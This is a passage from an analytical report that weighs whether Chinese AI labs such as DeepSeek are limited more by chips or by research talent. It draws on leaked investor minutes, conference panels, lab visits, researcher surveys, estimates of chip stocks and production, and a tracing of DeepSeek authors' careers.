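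He is much less worried about a shortage of ordinary skilled staff. According to Momentum Works, when an investor asked about the shortage at companies that build on DeepSeek's models, he replied that such shortages last two or three years at the start of any industry, as they did for web developers, server engineers and pilots. He said the same applies to model companies. His examples all involve skills that people can learn in a course or a first job, so they are a fair argument against a lasting shortage of skilled staff. They are weak evidence about the supply of people who can choose a research direction, because no course teaches that.

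Liang describes a limit on data that neither chips nor money would remove. Advanced training now needs large amounts of expert-made material, such as difficult tasks with reliable answers. The minutes call this work high-quality labelling, and Liang says half of DeepSeek's core researchers are doing it. He says American companies started earlier, while Chinese ones have only been doing it seriously for about six months, and the pace at which they can expand "has a ceiling that isn't set by money or cards". He expects Chinese developers to have largely dealt with the problem within a year, but a few answers earlier he says labelling is too expensive for a company with DeepSeek's capital. These two answers are hard to reconcile. Either way, labelling takes up the time of the people best able to do research, so to that extent DeepSeek is short of skilled labour, whatever Liang says about talent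 in general.

Liang's comments on new ideas fit worst with the view that progress depends mainly on chips. He believes the next big step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after training, as a new employee does. Nobody has found a method that works. He says the search uses very few chips but needs ideas from many people thinking about the problem. If he is right, a Chinese laboratory could make the next breakthrough on the chips it has now. But he may be too optimistic, since a promising method may still need an expensive large-scale test.

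### The AGI-Next panel

Several of Liang's competitors discussed the same questions in public, without him, at AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Li Guangmi, who moderated the panel, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what that would take. ChinaTalk published the answers in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), an abridged translation.

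Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20% and called that very optimistic. He thought total American compute might exceed China's by a factor of 10 to 100, but he was more bothered by how each side used it. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research for the next generation of models, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". He also said Qwen's first small model, with 1.8 billion parameters, began as an internal tool because the team could not run every experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version.

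If serving customers takes 80% of a company's chips, a lab with a tenth of its rival's total chips could have much less than a tenth of its rival's research compute. National or company totals would then understate the gap. But Alibaba also decides how to split its chips, and it could turn away cloud customers and give those chips to Lin. It has commercial reasons not to, and would still have them with twice as many chips.

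Lin saw some benefit in being poor. Rich laboratories, he said, waste chips on models that turn out to be useless and have little incentive to design their algorithms and hardware together. But he also regrets that Alibaba missed a chance to design a chip around its models. In 2021 the company's chip designers asked him whether models would still use the Transformer design three years later, since a new chip takes about three years to produce. Lin replied that he did not even know whether he would still be at Alibaba, and neither side understood the other. The US chip rules did not exist yet, so this was a failure of foresight and communication.

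Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more optimistic. He gave no number but thought the chance was quite high, because Chinese companies quickly reproduce any discovery and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. One condition was progress in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, for which China depends on old or foreign machines. He said this would matter "if compute ultimately becomes the bottleneck", which suggests he did not think compute was already the bottleneck. The other conditions were better software to make Chinese chips usable and business customers willing to pay Chinese developers.

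He thought researchers' attitudes mattered more than any of these. He said China had many strong people who would eagerly work on something once others had proved it possible, but it might not have enough who would take very risky bets. "Whether we can lead a new paradigm may be the core issue", he said. Chinese teams were confident of mastering the training of large models on text within months because, although it was hard, others had shown it could be done. He said people hesitated to work on long-term memory and continual learning, which were still unproven.

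A shortage of chips can produce this caution, since a laboratory with enough chips for only two large experiments a year will use both to test something safe. Yao's example of continual learning is harder to explain that way, because Liang says research in that field uses hardly any chips. If both are right, something other than compute is holding people back there. Yao thought much of it was a matter of time, because OpenAI had begun this kind of work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023, and a shared sense of what is worth trying takes years to develop. He also thought research culture might differ more among American laboratories than between American and Chinese ones.

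Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's chief scientist, was more pessimistic about the present. In his talk he warned against taking comfort from China's strength in open models, which anyone can download. He said the best American models are mostly closed, so comparing open models overstates China's position, and the real gap might still be widening. On the panel he added that China was behind in research, particularly in company laboratories. He saw hope in a younger generation willing to take risks, and wanted the government to help create conditions for people like Lin to spend less time on delivery and more on new ideas.

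He also said that a chip shortage had kept university professors from working on large models. Until recently, a company might have ten thousand suitable chips and a university one or none. He thought the ratio had since fallen to about ten to one, and expected new ideas to come from academia as a result. If his numbers are roughly right and Chinese universities start producing original work on model design over the next few years, that would support Liang's claim that talent follows compute.

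The fourth panellist, Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, avoided the choice. He recalled that the internet also began in the United States and that China caught up through applications such as WeChat, and he was more hopeful about consumer products than business ones. Li, the moderator, closed by calling for more capital and compute for young researchers. He said that if they had chips for three to five years, China might have three to five Ilyas of its own, referring to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the field's best-known research leaders. Li thus thought compute could eventually produce senior leaders as well as skilled staff, though this would not help a laboratory that needs a research director now.

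When asked whether the main bottleneck was compute, data or algorithms, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that the answer changes over time, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. He said people first thought algorithms were the key, and later worried about running out of data.

### What visitors heard in the laboratories

In the spring of 2026, a group of American and British writers and researchers toured Chinese AI companies and met staff beyond the senior people who speak at conferences. One of them, Nathan Lambert, has built open language models at Ai2, an American research institute. His *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published in Interconnects in May, describes visits to Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, Tsinghua and several other developers.

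He found "desperation for more Nvidia chips." Everyone told him they would progress faster with more of them, and he thought it obvious that they would buy any they could get. Staff spoke well of Huawei's and other alternative chips for inference but regarded Nvidia's as the standard for training. This agrees with what Liang and Lin say, and it comes from more junior people, who have less need to impress investors.

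Lambert was struck by how many of the main contributors were students. He writes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer internships, and that Google may keep its interns away from the important work. Kevin Xu, who was on the same trip, writes in Interconnected (2026) that internships at the Chinese labs last one or two years and give interns the same access to data, compute and internal systems as full-time staff. He adds that the interns' average age is in the mid-twenties and that most of them studied only in China.

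Lambert thinks this is mostly a strength, though it could also be a sign that experienced people are scarce and students are filling the gap. Building a language model now takes a lot of careful, unglamorous work on data and training code, which students do willingly. They also absorb new methods quickly and have no old theories to defend. He contrasts this with American laboratories, where senior researchers are rumoured to fight over whose idea goes into the final model. He calls Chinese laboratories "perfect fast-followers". So he agrees with Liang that China has plenty of talent.

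Lambert is less sure about original research. Leaders at the more academic laboratories told him that they wanted a more ambitious culture that opens new fields. Some technical leaders doubted that this would happen soon because it would require large changes to education and incentives, though they had good reason to blame the chip ban instead. However, staff at other laboratories told him that DeepSeek had the best research taste in China.

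American developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practises during reinforcement learning. They can buy these from an industry of suppliers. Chinese researchers told Lambert that the environments they could buy at home were of poor quality, so they often built their own. That work takes up researchers' time, which reduces the advantage China gets from having so many of them.

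A reader who claimed to work at one of the laboratories on the tour replied under the article on Interconnects. The reader wrote that rivalry between Chinese laboratories was real and that staff had probably just hidden it from a visitor. The engineering culture Lambert admired did help with execution and speed, but the reader doubted it would be enough to build a superintelligence. That would also take people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence" and thinking that draws on science, politics and morality. In practice, the reader said, a narrow engineering mindset and power tended to drown these out. The reply does not mention chips and is only loosely about the ability to find new methods. The reader is anonymous, but was not speaking as a host.

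Another member of the group warns in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that the visitors met only a few people at each company, and that those people were doing their best to make a good impression. A Chinese newspaper quoted one source from the tour who called it a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. Admissions that don't help sell models, such as the doubts about original research, therefore deserve more weight than praise for hard-working students.

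The Lingua Sinica writer thought Chinese laboratories still emulate more than they innovate. The laboratories use Anthropic's Claude to write code, although it is not available in China, and judge new models by Western evaluations. Liang began hiring language-model researchers only after ChatGPT had become popular. This is consistent with a shortage of people who set research directions. A sensible company with few chips would also behave this way, because following a proven route wastes less computing power.

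### Surveys of AI researchers

Interviews overrepresent people who like giving them. In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a more systematic method, a survey, and published the results in 2023 as "The Main Resource is the Human". The survey covered people working on AI in the United States, not China, and predates ChatGPT, so its results are mainly of historical interest. People in policy debates still cite the title as though it settled whether researchers or computing power matter more.

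*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes how CSET drew up a survey list of about 27,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, plus nearly 4,000 with technical AI jobs in industry. CSET received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together less than 2% of the list. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities.

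| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the success of your most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if your project's budget doubled | 52% | About a fifth | About a fifth |

The second question is close to the one that Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to ask their research managers, and respondents favoured people by more than two to one. They also said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers or data than for lack of compute. Even so, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. In the field as a whole, 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven progress in the previous decade, and 31% strongly agreed that better algorithms had. For the next decade, the figures were 40% for compute and 53% for algorithms.

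CSET reported in its summary that researchers who already used a lot of compute worried more about getting enough of it and more often made it their first spending priority. Frontier laboratories use the most compute, so these responses are more useful here than the averages. A university group that trains small vision models on a few chips would naturally prefer another researcher to another server, but that preference has little bearing on DeepSeek. Micah Musser, the report's lead author, argued at the time that policy should suit AI research as a whole and not "a few important but anomalous language models", which are now the subject of the argument over chip controls.

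A later survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025, covered a different question. It found that 76% of 475 researchers thought adding compute and data to current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI, according to zohaibahd in *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. A researcher could believe this and still think that a laboratory with few chips will fall behind. Nobody appears to have put CSET's questions to the staff of Chinese frontier laboratories, which would be a fairly cheap way to get better evidence than the anecdotes.

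### Who gains from blaming chips

A chip shortage is the most comfortable explanation the head of a Chinese lab can give for lagging behind. He can blame a foreign government without insulting his staff, and he can offer investors something to pay for. Liang has a particular reason to prefer this explanation. If his only core interest is to keep his team together, he can hardly tell investors that the team is holding DeepSeek back, because its members would soon hear of it.

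The AGI-Next panel met while the Chinese government was deciding whether to let companies buy the H200. One analyst suggested that the speakers were lobbying for permission, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). That would explain why they were so frank about American superiority in front of a Chinese audience. Liang's investors included a state AI fund, so even his private remarks may have reached officials.

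When it comes to US policy, though, Chinese lab leaders have a reason to play down the effect of the chip ban. Someone who wanted the US government to relax its controls would do better to call them useless, as Nvidia's chief executive has often done, because American supporters of the ban can quote any Chinese founder who says it hurts. Liang said so to the press in 2024, when he was not trying to raise money, and apparently again in private in 2026, when he was, which makes it more likely that he believes it.

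The minutes also contain remarks that were not meant for the public. The host asked the investors not to pass on figures, especially chip numbers. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said his larger competitors needed Huawei's chips more than he did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", which he would not have wanted the US government to read. But he also had to persuade the investors that the chip shortage was serious enough to require their money but not so serious that the money would be wasted. ChinaTalk notes that they asked about training on Chinese chips more than about anything else. Liang therefore had a reason to sound optimistic when he forecast that the software for these chips would be fully adequate within a year.

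People who stress vision and daring also stand to gain from that view. Yao had just taken a senior research job at Tencent, and companies pay more for research leaders if they think such people are rare. Liang was recruiting when he said in 2024 that originality mattered more than money, and he told the interviewer that the best people want to work on the hardest problems.

Even people with nothing to sell are biased towards the chip explanation, because a shortage of chips is easier to notice than a shortage of good leadership. A researcher who waits three days for a place on the cluster knows that chips are short, but has no similar sign that a better director would have chosen a different research direction. Staff will therefore report a shortage of chips more reliably, even when weak leadership is the bigger problem.

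The founders' spending is more reliable evidence of their priorities than their statements. According to Gelonghui, Liang planned to use the funding round to buy every Nvidia chip he could find at a tolerable price. The round also came with stock options that he thought were large enough to keep his longest-serving researchers from leaving.

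## Counts of chips and computing power

Laboratory heads have reasons to exaggerate their shortage of chips, but outsiders can estimate it independently. They rely mainly on chip sales, factory output, company filings and satellite images of data centres, none of which gives a precise count.

### How outsiders count chips

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 1.5 million sold there. The A100 was sold worldwide, so the number sold in China is largely a guess. ChinaTalk is most confident in its figures for legal imports, but even these seem unreliable. It counts about 237,500 A800s and H800s, less than a third of CSIS's 790,000. If CSIS is right, ChinaTalk's total for legal imports is too low by 170,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents, depending on how many of the missing chips were the weaker A800.

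To estimate factory output, analysts multiply the number of silicon wafers a plant can process by the number of chips on each wafer and by the yield, which is the share of chips that work. They then check whether there is enough memory to complete the chips. The main errors, which can be large, come from yields and hidden stockpiles of parts. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production that McGuire collected at the time ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 finished chips. In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI put the figure at 800,000.

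Company filings show spending and sometimes shipments, but the company that buys a chip is often not the one that uses it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

Satellite images show how large a data centre is and how much cooling it has. The analyst then has to infer which chips are inside, and how many.

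### One data centre, step by step

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In a study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing power from the air.

1. They identified four buildings with dense cooling equipment and worked out how much heat it could remove. This implies 286 megawatts of power for servers. About 76% of the server racks in the district are reportedly in use, which brings the figure down to 216 megawatts. Three of the buildings were running by August 2026 (in some images the cooling fans blur, so they must have been turning), and these three account for 170 megawatts.
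2. They used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were available four months before each building opened. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older Ascend 910Bs.
3. On paper, a 910C performs about 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an H100 about 989 trillion, so one 910C is worth 0.76 of an H100. The 910Cs therefore come to 79,800 H100-equivalents. The 910Bs, at a little over a third each, add about 3,000.

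That makes roughly 83,000. Cottier and Bye give 81,000, presumably because they round less along the way. They are 90% confident that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000.

Counting in H100 equivalents adds a further error, because the unit measures only a chip's theoretical speed. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C achieves 60% of an H100's performance in practice, according to McGuire. At that rate, the same chips are worth about 66,000 H100s. The unit may also understate the H20, which counts as only 0.15 of an H100 but is arguably better at inference, according to ChinaTalk.

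Even at 81,000, Horinger has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Electricity explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2's power draw at 946 megawatts, between five and six times Horinger's. Colossus 2 has 14 times the compute, so it gets about two and a half times as much from each watt, which makes China's plentiful power less of an advantage than it appears.

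Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. That is 74% more than in August 2026, while the compute used in a frontier training run has been growing more than fourfold a year.

### National totals

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on chips acquired up to roughly the end of 2025.

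| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total was calculated by adding the low ends together and the high ends together. It would be right if every error ran in the same direction, but it is too wide if the errors are independent. However, it leaves out problems such as the disagreement over the H800s.

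A companion article in ChinaTalk worked backwards from the compute needed to train and serve China's models and also reached about 2.8 million. Its author did not know the other result beforehand, but admits to a lot of guessing and says both results could be wrong. A Chinese government speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, it comes to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

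By Epoch AI's count, the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of five to one for the American advantage over China, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one. The ratios may differ partly because they refer to different dates, and the American stock is growing extremely fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the leading designers had sold before then.

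### Imports, smuggling and rental

Legal imports are the smallest uncertainty in the table, and they leave out the few H200s that have arrived since.

Estimates of smuggling are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. ChinaTalk's lower median comes partly from a simulation that randomly combined its assumptions 200,000 times. Its estimate for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after news broke of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than the same number of legally bought ones, since Nvidia does not service them when a large cluster breaks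 down.

Rented compute is the largest item and probably the hardest to estimate. ChinaTalk adds up known projects, mainly a ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, then subtracts chips sold to China, chips sold to companies that do not rent them out, and capacity reserved for American frontier laboratories. About 9 million remain, of which Chinese customers probably rent around 670,000, a third less than ChinaTalk's estimate.

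Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips for large-scale training. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest models, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can be used this way, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the same data centre. If ChinaTalk's estimate is about right, more than a third of China's compute was rented, and much of that now depends on US licences under the November rental rule.

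### What single developers have

A laboratory trains on its own chips, not the national total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google's custom chips alone come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents. That is more than ChinaTalk's figure for the whole of China. Google rents some of its compute to other developers, including Anthropic.

The numbers for DeepSeek are much smaller and inconsistent. By one unconfirmed figure, it has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, the H100's generation. The leaked minutes add 16,000 Ascend 950s that Huawei had allocated to DeepSeek, fewer than the larger internet companies got, according to ChinaTalk. An Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of an H100, so the combined stock would be roughly 28,000 H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project puts DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced compute at barely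 1%, which would have been nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

The same source puts OpenAI's share at 5% to 10%, or 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents. If DeepSeek has 28,000, OpenAI has at least 35 times as much computing power, whereas Liang reportedly told investors it had 20 times as much. The 28,000 figure omits any chips that DeepSeek may have rented or smuggled. Liang thinks a model on the American scale requires 50,000 GB300s, which equal about 125,000 H100s. Without rented or smuggled chips, DeepSeek would have less than a quarter of that.

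Larger Chinese companies have more computing power. Carnegie reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Each B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so this contract gives Tencent access to 37,500 H100-equivalents, more than the lower estimate for DeepSeek's total.

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The first figure is a rough count, but the second depends on how well research divides into parallel work, which chip counts don't measure. Chip counts measure how scarce compute is in China, but not what Chinese researchers would achieve with more of it.

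### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are far less powerful, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the top of the range Epoch AI considers plausible, the figure is still only 6%.

Other forecasts were lower. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites one of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for 2026, which is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% to 2% of American production. In December 2025 McGuire's main forecast was that Huawei would make a million chips in 2026. His deliberately aggressive case was 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000 in 2025, more than most analysts had estimated. McGuire's conclusion about market share still holds, because even his aggressive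 case gave Huawei only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 in late 2026. But in a system that large, distant chips have to share connections, which can delay the data they need. Epoch AI considers linking chips the area where Huawei is most competitive, though Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the largest system works.

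### Lithography, yield and memory

Lithography mainly limits how good Chinese chips are. Because of the equipment controls, SMIC has to print fine circuits in several passes with older machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

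Making the same circuits with worse equipment also produces more defects. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives SMIC's reported yield as below 50% in mid-2025, against 90% for TSMC at the same chip generation. Larger processors are more likely to contain a defect. If half of all 665-square-millimetre processors work, about two-thirds of 400-square-millimetre ones will, assuming that defects fall at random. This is probably why Huawei made a similar reduction in processor size between the 910C and the 950. The smaller processors also partly explain why the 950 is slower on paper than the chip it replaces.

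The number of AI chips China can make depends more on memory than on its capacity to make processors. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions of them a year. China does not have enough memory for anything close to that number.

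Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Epoch estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year, 750,000 use slower, more ordinary memory, 430,000 use foreign stacks stockpiled or smuggled earlier, 80,000 use newly smuggled memory, and only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had only that Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's or less through 2028.

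More memory would narrow China's computing gap with Nvidia less than it narrows the memory gap. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the gap in computing power is about 200-fold. By 2028 the memory ratio should fall to 11, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should rise to 9, leaving a gap of about 100-fold. Once China has more memory, the weakness of its processors, and therefore its lithography, will matter more.

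### What Chinese chips can do

Chinese chips are closer to Nvidia's in inference, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it calculates. Huawei's 950DT has about a seventh of the B300's processing power but half its memory speed. It probably costs about half as much, so Epoch AI thinks the two may offer about the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei has tailored a sister chip, the 950PR, to the stage of inference that needs less memory speed, when the model processes the user's input.

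Chinese companies have relied mainly on Nvidia chips for training. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. In mid-2025 ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. Software is a large part of the reason. Developers complain that Huawei's software crashes often and is poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

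This may be changing. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim alongside Liang's. In mid-2025, the largest runs Huawei had disclosed used only several thousand chips. If Meituan's run went as described, it would show that large-scale training on Chinese hardware is possible, though it might take far more chips and engineering time.

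Huawei cannot make enough of these chips to meet demand in China. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had shelved plans to sell them worldwide for this reason.

### Controls, budgets and fragmentation

China would have less computing power than the United States even without export controls. Before the controls took effect, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. The same share of its 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents, at least five times what Huawei will make. If American companies bought nearly all the rest, they would get three to four times as much as Chinese companies.

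The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reached a similar result with a different method. It estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if there were no exports and no smuggling, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip. On these figures, export controls with no leaks would multiply the gap by about eight, and the remaining fourfold gap has other causes. A later analysis by the institute estimated that, without exports, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much compute as China.

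Some chips get past the actual controls, so these have had a smaller effect. If Parrack's ratio of nine to one is right and the ratio without controls would have been three or four to one, the controls have made the gap two to three times as large as it would have been. This estimate is rough because it compares a stock of chips built up over years with a single year's production. It also assumes that Chinese companies would have increased their spending as fast as American ones.

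Smaller budgets look like an alternative explanation. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* blames both export controls and limited capital, especially for startups. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. According to McGuire, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones in late 2025. Taken at face value, that spending gap could account for most of a ninefold difference in compute.

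But McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend little mainly because the export controls keep them from getting chips. Liang complained that DeepSeek could not find enough chips to spend its money on, which supports McGuire's view. Money would limit DeepSeek too, though. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger, which has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, cost $6.4 billion. The $7.4 billion DeepSeek raised in its funding round would pay for little more than one such site. Alibaba and ByteDance could afford far more, so the controls probably explain more of their shortage than of a startup's.

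Another possible cause is that China spreads its chips over too many developers. Blablová and Rahman counted dozens, and thought this was one reason Huawei's chips were unlikely to produce a leading model. A single project with all of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents would have had more compute than OpenAI. But the United States also divides its chips. The AI Futures Project's figures give DeepSeek about a fifteenth of China's compute, and OpenAI between a fifteenth and a seventh of America's. Parrack's ratios even imply that compute is more concentrated in China, because the gap between leading laboratories is smaller than the gap between the countries. Spreading chips over many developers could well explain why DeepSeek has so little compute, if the lower estimate of its stock is right. It explains less well why the best-supplied Chinese companies trail their American rivals, although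 pooling chips would still be one way for China to catch up.

Beijing has recently added to the shortage itself. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output, since an H200 calculates as fast as an H100.

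## Career records and job advertisements

Capable researchers are harder to count than chips, because no sales figures or satellite images show who can do frontier work. Public records help a little. DeepSeek names its staff on its papers, so outsiders can look up where those people have studied and worked. Chinese developers' job advertisements also show what sort of people they want.

### Tracing DeepSeek's authors

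In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's R1 paper and four earlier DeepSeek papers. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published the study in April 2025.

The five papers credit 223 people. In February 2025 Zegart and Johnston looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. OpenAlex gives each author a profile that lists their papers and the institution they gave on each one. Putting those papers in date order produces a rough career history. Zegart and Johnston had histories for 201 people after dropping those with no profile or no recorded institution.

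These histories leave out anything that produced no publication, such as a master's degree abroad or two years at a company that keeps its research secret. The 223 also include some people who were not researchers. Of the 197 people on the V3 paper, 47 worked only on data annotation, business or compliance.

Zegart and Johnston found that 111 of the 201 authors had only ever listed Chinese affiliations. Another 49 had at some point had a US affiliation, 31 of them for just one year. A group of 31 authors, which Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, worked on all five papers. The Key Team's median citation count was 501, against 249 for DeepSeek's authors as a whole. Zegart and Johnston took this as evidence against the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced people.

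In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published a sequel by the same two researchers, *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*. It adds the papers on V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026).

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| People with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
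| Any US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations, everyone | 249 | 681 |
| Size of the Key Team | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations, Key Team | 501 | 1,200 |

The update also finds that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China. If "internationally mobile" means everyone with an affiliation outside China, that is about 89 of 126 people.

The V3 paper credited about 150 people with research and engineering in December 2024. The V4 paper credits nearly 300, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). DeepSeek thus roughly doubled its technical team in 16 months, and by Liang's account, at the end of that time it had the money to buy more chips but could not find enough of them. If people who can do frontier work under direction were very scarce in China, DeepSeek should have had more trouble hiring. However, some of the newcomers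 may be interns, and DeepSeek may be crediting people more freely.

### Authors who share a name

OpenAlex can mistake two people with the same name for one person, and Zegart and Johnston don't describe any step to prevent this. The risk is unusually high for Chinese names because international papers print them in Pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters, which makes many different names look identical.

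*Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) shows that writing Chinese names in Pinyin loses information useful for matching papers to people. Its matching method, which was designed for Chinese names, made no false matches when the names were in Chinese characters, but about 5% of its matches were wrong when they were in Pinyin. OpenAlex probably does worse because it is a general catalogue.

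*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) gives some reason to think otherwise. It reports a hand check of 100 machine-learning researchers, in which OpenAlex had assigned papers correctly for 96. But those researchers had published at leading conferences between 2003 and 2012, when far fewer authors at those conferences were Chinese.

DeepSeek's later papers mark people who have left the company, so some of the career histories can be checked against them, and several look wrong.

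- Zegart and Johnston list four authors who appear never to have studied or worked in China, including one at Intel in the United Kingdom. All four are on the author list of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published ten months after the OpenAlex search, and none has a departure mark.
- They name three people as examples of researchers who moved from China to the United States and stayed there. The V3.2 paper lists all three as current members of DeepSeek's team.
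- They have Liang Wenfeng moving back and forth between China and the United States. Liang took both of his degrees at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and then went into Chinese finance, so at least part of this history probably belongs to another Wenfeng Liang.
- About a dozen of the 65 US institutions in the study are hospitals, medical centres or drug companies. One DeepSeek author supposedly worked at Boston Children's Hospital in 2025.

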